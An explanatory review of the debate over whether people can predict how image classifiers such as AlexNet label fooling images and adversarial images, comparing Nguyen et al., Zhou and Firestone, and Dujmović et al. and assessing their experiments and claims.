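# Whether people can predict how neural networks label fooling images

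## What fooling images are and what people were asked about them

A fooling image shows no recognisable object, but an image classifier labels it as a familiar thing with high confidence. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns every picture one label from a fixed list. For example, AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, labels a picture of red cross-hatched lines on a white background "baseball" with at least 99.6% confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated this image and several thousand others in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, and they took the results as a sign that people and classifiers recognise objects in different ways.

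Few people would look at those lines and say "baseball". But someone who hears the label first may remember that a baseball has red stitching on white leather, and the label then seems less strange. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested about 1,800 people online and concluded that people can guess such labels. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data, ran five experiments of their own, and concluded that the agreement between people and classifiers is weak and depends on which images and answer options the experimenter presents. "Adversarial images" include both fooling images and perturbed images, which are ordinary pictures altered so that a classifier changes its label. The disagreement matters because some psychologists and neuroscientists use classifiers as models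 of human vision, and a model that relies on features no person would use is a poor one.

### How a classifier arrives at a label

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million adjustable parameters, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They set the parameters by training the network on about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures sorted by what they show. Each photograph has one of 1,000 labels. Some labels are everyday words such as "bagel" or "volcano", while others make fine distinctions, such as between the Japanese spaniel and the Blenheim spaniel.

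For any picture, the last layer of the network produces 1,000 numbers, one score for each label. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If z₁ to z₁₀₀₀ are the scores, the share for label i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

The machine label is the label with the largest share, and the literature calls that share the classifier's confidence. Confidence depends only on the gaps between scores, because adding the same amount to all 1,000 scores leaves every share unchanged. If the other 999 labels have equal scores, a label about 11.5 points above them gets a share of 99%, and one about 16 points above them gets 99.99%. A confidence of 99% for "bagel" therefore measures how far its score is above the others, not how much the picture looks like a bagel.

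The formula also gives the classifier no way to answer "none of these". The shares must add up to 1 across the 1,000 labels, and none of those labels means "no object here". The closest the classifier can come is to give every label an equal share of 0.1%. Nguyen and colleagues had thought this might happen with unrecognisable pictures, which would have been reassuring.

### How Nguyen and colleagues evolved the images

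They used an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that repeatedly makes random changes to candidates and keeps the best. The candidates were images, and an image's fitness, which decided whether it was kept, was the classifier's confidence in some label for it. The particular algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores the best image so far for every label. At each step it picks one of the stored images, alters it at random and runs the result through the classifier. The altered image replaces the stored image for any label on which it scores higher. Altering the best "starfish" image can therefore produce a new best image for a different label.

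The way the algorithm stores an image determines what the random changes alter. In the direct encoding, each pixel of a colour image has its own three numbers (hue, saturation and brightness), so a 256 by 256 image is a list of 196,608 independent numbers. They start as random noise, and each initially has a 10% chance of mutating, which halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting images look like television static.

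The indirect encoding stores a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Mutation changes this network, so one change can affect the whole picture. The network's functions tend to produce regular patterns. For example, a bell curve applied to the horizontal position gives left-right symmetry, and a sine wave applied to the vertical position gives repeating bands. Evolution starts with the simplest networks and adds parts over time. The resulting images have stripes, grids, blobs and repeated motifs in clean colours, including the red stitching.

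Nguyen and colleagues ran both encodings against two classifiers, AlexNet and LeNet. LeNet is a much smaller network that sorts handwritten digits from the MNIST collection into ten labels. The search's success varied a good deal across the four resulting sets of images.

| Classifier and its training pictures | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST digits | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
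| LeNet, MNIST digits | indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet photographs | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet photographs | indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

LeNet was easy to fool. Static rarely fooled AlexNet, and the search found static that AlexNet labeled with at least 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 labels. The striking examples of static that AlexNet labels "robin" or "armadillo" are therefore exceptions. Regular patterns worked much better, with high-confidence images for most labels, though they did less well for the many dog and cat labels.

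Nguyen and colleagues also ran AlexNet on 50,000 real photographs that it had not trained on. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) reports a median confidence of 60.3% over all of them, 86.7% where the label was right and 33.7% where it was wrong. The typical regular fooling image scores 88.11%, about as high as a photograph that AlexNet labels correctly, so a user cannot tell the two apart from the confidence alone.

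Some fooling images made for one classifier also fool others, which is known as transfer. Nguyen and colleagues evolved regular images against one classifier, then showed them to a second with the same design and training but different random starting values. On average, both gave the same label to 64.4% of the ImageNet images, but only 6.1% received the same label with at least 99% confidence from both. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, the match fell to roughly one image in five. With 1,000 labels to choose from, that is still far more than chance would produce, so the images must contain something that several classifiers learn from the same photographs.

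Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier of this type labels such pictures so confidently because it learns only to divide the space of possible pictures into regions, one per label. The training photographs fill a small part of this vast space, so a region can extend far beyond anything that resembles them. An evolved picture can lie deep inside the "baseball" region, far from both its border and any picture of a baseball. A model that estimated how probable a picture is could discount such cases, but in 2014 no model of that sort could handle ImageNet. On this account, a fooling image needs only the features that distinguish a label from the others, not everything else that makes up the object.

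### Did people select the images?

The answer matters for every experiment that follows, since images that people had bred to look like things would be a poor test of whether people can make sense of images made for a machine. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a later critical blog post, traces the images to Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. It suggests that visitors may have favoured pictures that resembled real objects.

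The worry that people helped select the fooling images comes from a misreading. Nguyen and colleagues defined fitness for those images as the classifier's confidence, and no person took part in the selection. The Picbreeder images in one of their figures are a separate set, included to show that the indirect encoding can produce pictures that both people and classifiers recognise. The researchers write that they had hoped the fooling images would be recognisable too, but they were not.

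A computer generated the fooling images, but people chose which ones to show in the tests. Nguyen and colleagues ran the evolution several times, so they had more than one image per label. Dujmović and colleagues point out that each of the 48 regular images in Zhou and Firestone's tests came from a set of five for its label.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to supply the missing "none of these" option. They added a 1,001st label, filled it with 9,000 fooling images, retrained AlexNet and evolved new images against the retrained network. The median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also gave the new label to 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images. It had learned to spot the style of the drawing program, which is much easier than learning that a picture shows nothing. The same method failed with LeNet, where the search still reached a median confidence of 99.15%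 after fifteen rounds.

### The claim about human eyes

Nguyen and colleagues describe their images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", a phrase others have repeated many times. They based this description on looking at the images themselves and ran no experiment to test it. The only outside judgement they mention came from the jury of a student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted some of the images and gave them an award. Five years later, Zhou and Firestone remarked that surprisingly little work had tested the assumption on people.

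The body of the paper is also more qualified than its abstract. Nguyen and colleagues write that people would not guess the label from the image alone, but can often see where it comes from once they know it. The "starfish" image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" image has a grid of buttons. Among the MNIST images, those that LeNet labels "1" tend to have vertical bars. A few evolved images, including the chain-link fence, computer keyboard and strawberry, do resemble the object, and the paper shows some of them next to real photographs. These examples from the paper's own figures show that "totally unrecognizable" was too strong for the regular images as a group.

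### What people had to do

In most of the experiments, people chose from labels on the screen instead of coming up with their own. This was a forced choice, meaning they had to pick one even if none seemed right. One option was the machine label, and the others were foil labels, which are wrong answers that the experimenter supplies.

In the simplest version of Zhou and Firestone's test, a person sees a fooling image, such as a round golden blob that AlexNet labels "bagel", with two buttons under it. One button says "bagel" and the other shows a foil label, such as "pinwheel", drawn at random from the labels of the other images. The chance level, meaning the agreement with AlexNet expected from random picking, is 50%, or 24 matches over 48 images. In a harder version, all 48 labels are on the screen at once, so the chance level is 1 in 48 (2.08%), or one match over the whole set. Agreement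 of 10% would therefore be far below chance in the two-button test but nearly five times the chance level in the 48-label test.

Agreement above the chance level shows that something in the picture guided the choice, but not what it was. A person who notices only that the blob is yellowish and round will prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" every time, but will have no basis for choosing if the foil label is "pretzel". To address this, Zhou and Firestone ran a version in which the foil was the classifier's second-ranked label, which for this image is "pretzel". The two groups disagree about, among other things, whether that is the hardest foil for people.

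People also had fewer labels to choose from than AlexNet, between two and 48 rather than 1,000. Zhou and Firestone answer that classifiers do not name things freely either, but choose the best label from the vocabulary they have. This seems to justify giving people a list, but it does less to justify such a short one. Cutting 1,000 labels to 48 removes most of the alternatives that might fit the picture as well or better, and people who see "bagel" among the 48 do not have to think of a bagel themselves.

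### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Unrecognizable" ordinarily means that people can't name an image unaided, and on this point the two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Zhou and Firestone themselves think people probably couldn't identify fooling images without some idea of the available labels. Even when they asked people what each picture was, without mentioning a machine, they kept the list of 48 labels.

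The forced-choice experiments test whether people can pick the machine label from a list. People can succeed in ways that have little to do with recognition, such as ruling out labels for objects of the wrong colour.

Researchers who use classifiers as models of vision want to know whether people rely on the same features as the classifier. Matching answers can't settle this by themselves, because a click records which label a person chose but not which part of the picture prompted it. Nguyen and colleagues tested the classifier more directly by erasing some of the repeated elements from their images. The classifier's confidence often dropped, if only slightly, and they inferred that AlexNet responds more to local details than to an object's overall shape. Other researchers have studied the question by flashing perturbed images at people for a fraction of a second.

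The blog post argues that when a fooling image really does look like the object, agreement between people and the classifier shows only that the classifier has learned what the object looks like, which nobody doubted. On that view, only the baffling images count as evidence, and the chain-link fence does not. That seems too strict, because part of what Nguyen and colleagues claimed was that the images are baffling, and finding that some are not is a result. But the post is right that a high score on the fence doesn't show whether people can predict the labels for the static.

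Zhou and Firestone also distinguish between looking like a thing and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A person who chooses "baseball" for the red lines may mean only that they look more like a baseball than like a roof, but the test has no option for saying so. Softmax can't express this either, which is why Zhou and Firestone think a classifier's 99% confidence may mean less than it seems.

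## The case that people can predict the labels

In VentureBeat's *humans can predict how machines misclassify adversarial images* (2019), Chaz Firestone recalls noticing a logic behind some of the sillier errors that classifiers make. He could understand why a picture might be "armadillo-ish" to a classifier. Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou, both from Johns Hopkins University's psychology department, wanted to know whether other people would see the logic too.

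"Humans can decipher adversarial images" reports eight experiments on five sets of images. Two sets are fooling images by Nguyen and colleagues, one of regular patterns and one that looks like television static. The other three are perturbed images: handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and 3D models of everyday objects with a misleading texture.

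### The task and the people who did it

Zhou and Firestone told people about a machine that identifies what a picture shows but sometimes "gives surprising answers". They said they had collected pictures that led to such answers, and asked people to guess what the machine had answered. They call this a "machine-theory-of-mind" task, after theory of mind, the psychologists' term for working out what someone else believes.

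With this instruction, a person can click "bagel" without believing that the picture shows a bagel. People can also infer from it that the obvious answer is probably wrong. This matters little for a golden blob, which has no obvious answer, but it matters a lot for a photograph of a daisy.

The 1,800 participants all came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had its own group of 200, except the one with 3D objects, which had 400. In most experiments, each person saw every image once, in random order, and clicked a button to answer. The buttons changed places at random, and the screen cleared for half a second between images. The published procedure doesn't mention telling people whether their guesses were right.

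Zhou and Firestone left out anyone who quit early or handed in incomplete data, and anyone whose median response time was under one second, because they had probably just clicked through. This removed 205 people, about one in nine. One of the experiments with 48 labels lost 39 of its 200 people, while the one with photographs lost only five. Leaving out careless clickers would tend to raise agreement, but Zhou and Firestone report that every result stayed statistically reliable with everyone included. They also put their data, code and materials online, which later allowed their critics to reanalyse the results.

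They report mean agreement only for Experiment 1. For all eight experiments, they report the percentage of people who matched the classifier more often than chance and the percentage of images whose machine label people picked more often than chance. They use these measures because raw agreement depends on attention, motivation and time spent as well as on the images. A tired person scores lower but may still score above chance.

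If everyone picked at random between two labels, about as many people would score below 50% as above it, so a group in which nearly everyone scores above 50% can't be guessing at random. But the measure ignores how far above chance each person scores. With 48 labels, two matches are enough to put a person above chance. Partly for this reason, Dujmović and colleagues later computed mean agreement for all eight experiments.

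| Experiment | Images | Options | Chance level | People kept | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 regular fooling images | machine label or random foil label | 50% | 185 | 98% | 94% |
| 2 | the same 48 | classifier's first or second choice | 50% | 181 | 91% | 71% |
| 3a | the same 48 | all 48 labels | 2.08% | 161 | 88% | 79% |
| 3b | the same 48, with the question "What is this?" | all 48 labels | 2.08% | 174 | 90% | 81% |
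| 4 | 8 static images | all 8 images, for a given label | 12.5% | 167 | 81% | 100% |
| 5 | 100 perturbed digits | the nine other digits | 11.1% | 164 | 89% | 73% |
| 6 | 22 photographs with a noise patch | machine label or random foil label | 50% | 195 | 87% | 100% |
| 7 | 106 textured 3D objects | machine label or random foil label | 50% | 368 | 83% | 78% |

### Four tests of the regular images

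In Experiment 1, people picked the machine label over a random foil label 74% of the time (95% confidence interval 72.9% to 75.5%). They favoured the machine label for 45 of the 48 images. Nearly everyone scored above 50%, so the result does not depend on a few keen observers.

In his signed review of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, Firestone explains that he and Zhou used the images that Nguyen and colleagues had displayed. They therefore can't be accused of picking images to suit their hypothesis. The set is still not a random sample of what the algorithm produces, because Nguyen and colleagues had selected some of the images to show how varied the results were.

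Zhou and Firestone worried that people might only have matched colours, so in Experiment 2 they replaced the random foil label with AlexNet's second-ranked label, such as "pretzel" for the golden blob. Most people still tended to pick AlexNet's first choice, and more people chose it than the alternative for 34 of the 48 images (71%). They concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features" that separate the classifier's answer from close competitors.

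They also concluded from the drop between the two experiments, from 94% of images to 71%, that people rank the labels roughly as AlexNet does. If so, AlexNet's second choice should be harder to reject than a random label but should still lose to its first choice, and the results fit both predictions. This is suggestive, but the drop would also occur if people simply found it harder to reject any label whose object resembles the image in colour and outline, whether or not they rank labels as AlexNet does.

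Two options are also very few compared with AlexNet's 1,000. Asking people to read 1,000 labels for each picture would be impractical, so in Experiment 3a Zhou and Firestone showed all 48 labels on the screen at once. Of the people they kept, 88% matched AlexNet at above-chance rates, and 79% of the images were matched at above-chance rates. *Taking a machine's perspective* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018), an earlier draft of the study, reported 92% of people and 85% of images for this experiment. Dujmović and colleagues counted 142 people out of 161, which agrees with the published 88%.

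Zhou and Firestone also used a measure that engineers use to score classifiers, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the top five guesses. For each image, they ranked the 48 labels by how many people had chosen them and checked whether the machine label was in the top five. It was for 63% of the images, against 10.4% (five in 48) expected from random picking. So the machine label was often among the more popular choices even when it wasn't the most popular.

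Firestone writes in his review that he and Zhou meant the test with 48 labels to be as hard as possible. People often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read every label, and someone who never noticed "bagel" on the screen could not choose it. He therefore considers a low raw score unsurprising in this test and finds it remarkable that people beat chance at all.

In Experiment 3b, Zhou and Firestone removed any mention of a machine from the instructions. They showed the same images and the same 48 labels but asked "What is this?", and then which label people would pick if they had to. Agreement with the machine was above chance for 90% of people and 81% of images, almost the same as before. They took this to mean that the agreement does not come from the odd task of imagining a machine's answer. Although people still had to choose from the list, this result is important for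 their case because a classifier doesn't try to guess another machine's label, so "What is this?" is closer to what it does.

### Television static

The regular images have parts a person can point to, such as red lines or a golden ring. The static images seem to have none, and "totally unrecognizable" sounds most plausible for them.

Experiment 4 reversed the task. All eight static images stayed on the screen while a label such as "robin" appeared beside five ordinary photographs of robins, and people had to pick the static image that fitted the label best. The photographs help because it is hard to know which features of a robin might survive in coloured noise without first looking at a few robins.

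Of the people kept in the analysis, 81% beat the chance level of one in eight, and people matched every image to its label more often than chance. For six of the eight labels, the static image that people chose most often was the right one. Eight images are a small sample, though, and the 95% interval for the share of images above chance runs from 63% to 100%. Zhou and Firestone mention that each image, viewed very closely, contains a small "object", often near the centre. That would explain how people could match the images to their labels, and it makes the images less featureless than they seem.

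People's accuracy also rose over the eight trials (its correlation with trial number was 0.79) and was reliably higher on the last trial than on the first. Zhou and Firestone suggest that familiarity with such images, or deliberate training, might make people better at predicting classifiers. But the experiment can't distinguish learning from elimination. A person who matches two or three images with some confidence can rule out those labels, which makes the remaining ones easier to place even if that person has learned nothing about static.

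Zhou and Firestone also use this experiment to discuss confidence. A classifier's confidence looks absurdly high partly because softmax exaggerates differences between scores. They suggest treating people's choices as votes and applying a similar function to them, which could produce "high confidence" from the human group too.

Suppose 100 people split 40, 30 and 30 over three labels. With the vote counts as scores, softmax gives the leading label about 99.99%. With the proportions 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 as scores, it gives that label about 36%. This supports the point that a weak preference can produce an extreme confidence figure. It also shows that the comparison depends on the scale of the scores, which training sets for a classifier but nothing sets for human votes.

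### Digits, patches and textures

The remaining experiments use perturbed images, which pose a different obstacle. People can see clearly what the picture shows and have to ignore that to predict the network's label.

Experiment 5 used 100 handwritten digits from an attack by Papernot and colleagues (2016), who altered a small share of the pixels until LeNet classified each image as a different digit. For example, LeNet might classify a 6 with a few added dashes as a 5. Papernot and colleagues had reported that people still gave the original answer, and inferred that people could not perceive the change. Zhou and Firestone ruled out the original digit and asked people how LeNet had classified each image. Of the participants who remained after exclusions, 89% did better than chance, and people chose LeNet's answer more often than chance for 73 of the 100 digits.

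The two results are compatible because a person can be certain that a digit is a 6 and still see that, if it had to be something else, it would be a 5. Zhou and Firestone acknowledge the weaknesses of this image set: the attack changed as many as 14% of the pixels, often in the middle of the digit, and there were only ten possible labels.

For Experiment 6 they therefore used LaVAN, an attack on photographs. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) replaced a square of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the picture, away from the main object. They chose an arbitrary target label, such as "jaguar", and adjusted the square in small steps, each of which raised the score for "jaguar" and lowered the score for the photograph's current label. The classifier was Inception V3, a later and more accurate network than AlexNet. To make a square that works on many pictures, they chose a new photograph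 and a new position at random for every step.

Zhou and Firestone used 22 of these images, each of which the machine had mislabelled with more than 75% confidence. People chose between the machine's label and another label picked at random from the set, with five photographs of each for reference. For a picture of a subway train, the options might be "milk can" and one other label. People favoured the machine's label for all 22 images.

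People may be able to predict the labels because of what the patches look like. Karmon and colleagues remark that for many labels the patch contains prominent features such as fur or eyes, and to some extent resembles a miniature version of the object. This could count against the experiment, since picking "jaguar" is easy if the patch looks like a small jaguar. For Zhou and Firestone, the resemblance counts in their favour, because the optimisation was set up only to raise one score and lower another, yet it produced something that people link to the right animal.

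Experiment 7 dealt with a limitation of most attacks on flat images, which stop working once someone rotates, blurs or rescales the picture. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found a way round this for the surfaces of 3D models. If x is the original texture and x′ the altered one, their method looks for the x′ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

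average over random views t of [ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here t(x′) is a picture of the object at a particular angle, distance and lighting. The first term rewards a texture for getting the target label, the second penalises visible colour differences from the original, and λ sets the balance between them. Because the average runs over many views, a texture that works only from the front does badly. In one demonstration, Inception V3 labelled a printed plastic turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.

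Athalye and colleagues picked their target labels at random, so if an orange becomes a "power drill", people can't find the answer by asking what an orange is usually mistaken for. Zhou and Firestone used 106 of these altered objects, all labelled with more than 95% confidence from at least three views, and showed people three views of each. As with the patches, people chose between the machine label and a random foil label, with photographs beside the labels. Each person judged 53 objects. Overall, 83% of people scored above chance, and people chose the machine label more often than chance for 78% of objects. For the other 23 or so objects, they performed at or below chance.

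### Why the answers might agree

Zhou and Firestone suggest that the images may share some core visual features with the objects in their machine labels, and that people notice these features once they know which labels are available. They add that this could help explain why fooling images transfer between classifiers. If an evolved picture contains something characteristic of baseballs, a second classifier trained on photographs of baseballs should respond to it as well.

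Zhou and Firestone also believe that they "stacked the deck" against their own hypothesis by their choice of images. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) had already shown that perturbed images can make people err, for example by mistaking an altered dog for a cat when the picture appears for 63 milliseconds. But they had built features of human vision, including a model of the retina, into the process that made the images. The attacks in Zhou and Firestone's experiments took no account of human vision, so any agreement between people and the classifier was a by-product of fooling the classifier.

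Zhou and Firestone accept that their participants probably did not recognise most of the images in the ordinary sense of glancing at an image and thinking of the object. Like the classifier, the participants were picking from a list. Zhou and Firestone give three reasons why the results are still interesting.

Labels and context normally help people to identify things, especially in blurred or ambiguous pictures, so it would be strange to call using them cheating when the picture is a fooling image. A person who sees an adversarial image outside the laboratory will also often know the possible answers. For example, someone who sees odd marks on a speed limit sign can assume that a computer might misread it as a different speed limit, and there are only a few of those.

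Zhou and Firestone's last reason is that psychologists distinguish quick, effortless recognition from slow, deliberate reasoning, but a classifier's design has no such division. They conclude that nobody can be sure that classifiers recognise anything either, and that people and classifiers may both just be "playing along" by picking the most suitable label. They acknowledge that this argument has a drawback, because the missing division may be a deeper difference between people and classifiers than any disagreement over labels.

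Zhou and Firestone also distinguish between looking like a thing and appearing to be that thing. They prefer to compare adversarial images to a snakeskin shoe, which has the features of a snake although no one takes it for one. Other writers have compared the images to visual illusions, in which the viewer's perception goes wrong. For Zhou and Firestone, the golden blob looks like a bagel without appearing to be one, and the classifier has no way to give that answer. "Perhaps CNNs [convolutional neural networks] would agree, if they could", they write.

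The distinction makes the label "bagel" much less strange, but nobody can check the final suggestion from the labels alone. AlexNet can give the blob and a photograph of a real bagel similar confidence, while a person tells them apart immediately. The argument therefore shows that the classifier's answer may be reasonable given its options, but not that the classifier contains anything corresponding to the difference between a bagel and something that resembles one.

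### The knowable noise conjecture

Zhou and Firestone turned their results into a general prediction, which they call the "knowable noise" conjecture. It holds that people will tend to judge that an attack's images resemble the objects in their machine labels, as long as the attack meets three conditions:

1. The noise is visible to a physical sensor, such as the eye.
2. The image is robust and transferable, so it keeps its machine label when someone rotates or rescales it, and it fools other classifiers too.
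3. The classifier under attack recognises a wide range of images as accurately as people do.

The conditions remove the cases where agreement would be least likely. People can't judge noise they can't see. An image that fools only one network may depend on a quirk of that network, and a poor classifier may make errors for no reason a person could guess. Zhou and Firestone's draft required only that the noise be "visible". The published version names a physical sensor, which also excludes changes that exist in a digital file but would never reach a camera or an eye.

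Their experiments support the conjecture less directly than one might expect, because most of the image sets fail to meet at least one condition. The version of AlexNet that Nguyen and colleagues used gave the wrong top label to 42.6% of its test photographs, and they report that some regular images score highly on one network but not on another. LeNet classifies only digits. Karmon and colleagues state that their patches work across photographs and positions, but only on the network used to train them. The 3D objects come closest to meeting the conditions, since they still fool Inception V3 when the view changes, and that network labels 78% of its test photographs correctly. However, people did not agree with the classifier more often on these objects than on the other image sets.

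None of this counts against the conjecture, since people might well match labels even for images that don't meet its conditions. But it means that the eight experiments suggested the conjecture without testing it. A proper test would need a good number of images from an attack that meets all three conditions. The conjecture is about what such attacks "tend" to produce, so one baffling picture would not refute it.

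### What they conceded

Zhou and Firestone expect people to be entirely unable to predict the labels of some images. Their example is a well-known photograph of a panda from Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), who altered every pixel slightly so that a classifier labelled it "gibbon". To a person it still looks like a panda, and Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in it, even in a forced choice.

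Zhou and Firestone don't think images with changes too small to see tell us much about how people and classifiers recognise objects. The effect is fragile, since a small rotation or change of size usually restores the original label, and a self-driving car that photographed the picture would almost certainly not be fooled. They also attribute people's failure to the limits of the eye and the screen more than to any difference in how people recognise objects. They give the same explanation for noise with pixel values beyond what a screen can show, which Karmon and colleagues produced and compared to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. Zhou and Firestone are more hopeful about visible attacks. For example, Brown and colleagues (2017) made a small sticker that causes classifiers to label a banana "toaster", and Zhou and Firestone point out that the sticker looks quite like a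 toaster.

Zhou and Firestone's own images include more awkward exceptions. In Experiment 1, people rejected the machine label for three of the 48 images, even though the alternative was a random label. Zhou and Firestone write that such images "better meet the ideal of an adversarial example", but admit that they could not have said in advance which images these would be. They therefore propose that developers test candidate images on people, and leave open whether an attack could ever produce only images that people can't decipher.

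The title *Humans can decipher adversarial images* makes sense only if "adversarial" covers any image made to fool a classifier. If the true adversarial images are the ones that people reject, then people cannot decipher them, by definition. In the wider sense, the result is that most of the images in these sets are less baffling than their makers supposed.

They also say that adversarial images remain a danger in practice, but suggest that people might help spot trouble. Firestone told VentureBeat that a radiologist who uses software to screen for cancer, or a person in a self-driving car, needs to know when the machine is likely to fail. The experiments lend this idea some support, but the task was easier because everyone in the machine-guessing tests knew that the machine had given a surprising answer, whereas a driver would first have to notice that something was wrong.

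### How much they claimed

The study makes a modest claim and a stronger one, and much of the later dispute is about which of them it should be taken to show. The modest claim is that human intuition offers "a more reliable guide to machine (mis)classification than has typically been imagined". The stronger claim comes in the discussion, where Zhou and Firestone write that the results imply "at least some meaningful degree of similarity" in the image features that people and machines use, or can use. They add that the challenge from adversarial images "may not be as simple as it appears", and that there may be other reasons to doubt the similarity. In the draft of this passage, they wrote more boldly that machine and human vision "may indeed have such overlap".

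Other sentences make stronger claims. The abstract describes human and machine classification of these images as "robustly related" and suggests that intuition may be a "surprisingly reliable guide". The report of Experiment 1 describes "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices". That phrase refers to how many people scored above chance, but a reader could easily take it to mean that people nearly always gave the machine's answer. They did so 74% of the time, in a test where guessing would match it 50% of the time.

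In his review, Firestone insists on the modest version of the claim. He quotes the sentence about intuition and notes that it is the one he and Zhou introduced with the word "conclude". He writes that they aimed to show that the images were not "totally unrecognizable", which requires only that people beat chance. He also reports that Anh Nguyen, the first author of the 2014 paper, agreed in a message that the phrase "might have been an overstatement".

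In their published reply, Dujmović and colleagues point out that Nguyen and colleagues claimed only that it is "possible to produce" such images. A few examples are enough to establish that claim, and the three images that people rejected in Experiment 1 do not contradict it. Dujmović and colleagues also argue that if Zhou and Firestone had wanted only to correct one phrase, they would not have opened their abstract by asking whether the human mind resembles the machines that mirror its performance.

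The modest claim follows from the data, and the critics accept that agreement is above chance in all eight experiments. The stronger claim depends on what people were responding to when they chose the machine label, and Firestone's defence on this point does not fit the paper well. He writes in the review that he and Zhou always thought people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. That was their worry after Experiment 1, but they designed Experiment 2 to rule it out and reported that people had appreciated "deeper features" instead. If AlexNet's second choice was not a hard enough alternative for people, Experiment 2 does not show that they used deeper features, and educated guessing is still enough to explain the agreement on the regular images.

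## The case that the agreement is weak and made by the test

In 2019, the year Zhou and Firestone published their study, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, psychologists at the University of Bristol, responded with a short reanalysis and two experiments in *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*. Their longer 2020 paper is worded more carefully and has a question for a title. Both papers argue that people beat chance in these tests because they make educated guesses, and that how well those guesses turn out depends on the test.

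### Narrowing down and guessing

AlexNet assigns each regular fooling image one of 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence. Dujmović and colleagues think that people instead notice a colour, a curve or a repeated shape, use it to rule out the labels that don't fit, and guess among the rest. Rows of small rectangles, for example, don't fit "monarch butterfly" but fit "remote control" about as well as "computer keyboard".

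A person who can narrow 48 labels down to ten, and then picks one of the ten at random, will match AlexNet on 10% of trials. That is almost exactly the mean agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated for the test with 48 labels. If the same person could rule out the same proportion of AlexNet's full set of labels, about 208 would remain, and the match rate would fall to roughly one in 200.

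The same calculation fits the two-option test less well. A random foil label would fall outside the group of ten about four times in five, so this person would pick the machine label about 90% of the time. Real people picked it 74% of the time, so they must narrow down the labels less reliably than that, or better for some pictures than for others.

An average of 10% could also mean that people recognised five of the 48 images and had no idea about the other 43. To find out which explanation fits better, Dujmović and colleagues analysed each image separately.

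### The 48 images one by one

They found that agreement was very uneven across images. It was high for a few, and these tend to be pictures that simply show the object. The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* gives the chain-link fence, the spotlight and the monarch butterfly as examples of the best-matched images.

A larger number of images had lower agreement that was still reliably above chance. These images have a feature of the object that many other objects share, such as the rectangles of a computer keyboard. For most images, people's answers were spread fairly evenly over many labels, and the most popular label was often not AlexNet's, even when agreement was above chance. Dujmović and colleagues put agreement for the remaining 21 of the 48 images "at or below chance levels".

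They also ranked the labels for each image by how many people had chosen them. AlexNet's label came first for only 12 of the 48 images when people guessed the machine's answer, and for 10 when people said what they saw themselves. On average it ranked 9th in the first case and 10th in the second.

An average rank of 9th is better than chance, since a label that had nothing to do with the picture would rank between 24th and 25th on average. Zhou and Firestone had found the machine label among the five most popular for 30 of the images (63%). For the overall average to be 9th, the label must have ranked around 20th on the other 18, which is little better than chance. So the images seem to fall into a majority that people can at least partly make sense of and a sizeable minority that they can't. This pattern doesn't fit either of the simple accounts, that people narrow every picture to ten labels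 or that they recognise five pictures outright.

The critics count 21 images at or below chance, but Firestone's review says that people picked the machine label more often than chance for 39 of the 48 images and less often for nine. Both counts can be right if "at or below chance" covers every image whose agreement was not reliably above chance. Of the 174 people who answered "What is this?", three or four would pick any given label by luck, and about nine would have to pick it before luck became an unlikely explanation. An image with six matches is therefore above chance in Firestone's count but apparently among the critics' 21. About a dozen images seem to fall between these two thresholds. The blog post applied a similar test to the other experiment with 48 labels and found 29 images reliably above chance.

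Firestone also objects to Dujmović and colleagues' statement that a "subset" of images drives the agreement, because the subset is 27 of 48 images. In the two-option test it is 41 of 48. Dujmović and colleagues replied that 27 of 48 is a subset and that they had printed the numbers. Both points are true, but most readers will take "subset" to mean a minority.

People's agreement with AlexNet varied widely from one image to the next. In a test in the 2019 paper, 198 people chose between ten labels for each of ten regular images, so about 20 would match AlexNet on any image by luck. On the best image 116 people matched it, and on the worst only ten did. Dujmović and colleagues argue that success would vary less between images if people could really work out how the classifier decides.

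The variation between images is better established than the conclusion drawn from it. People also recognize some blurred photographs more easily than others, which doesn't show that they can't see. But the variation is evidence against a general ability to predict the classifier's answers. AlexNet was about equally confident about all ten images, so a person with that ability should not have found some of them easy and others nearly impossible.

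The limits of the eye, which Zhou and Firestone cite, don't explain these failures for the regular images. Dujmović and colleagues point out that the same algorithm produced both the images that people match and those they reject, and there is no reason to think that only the rejected ones depend on invisible detail. Firestone accepts this for the regular images, but not for static. The critics add that some attacks on classifiers change only the colours of a photograph or the pose of the object in it, which anyone can see. They conclude that classifiers often rely on features that people can see but ignore.

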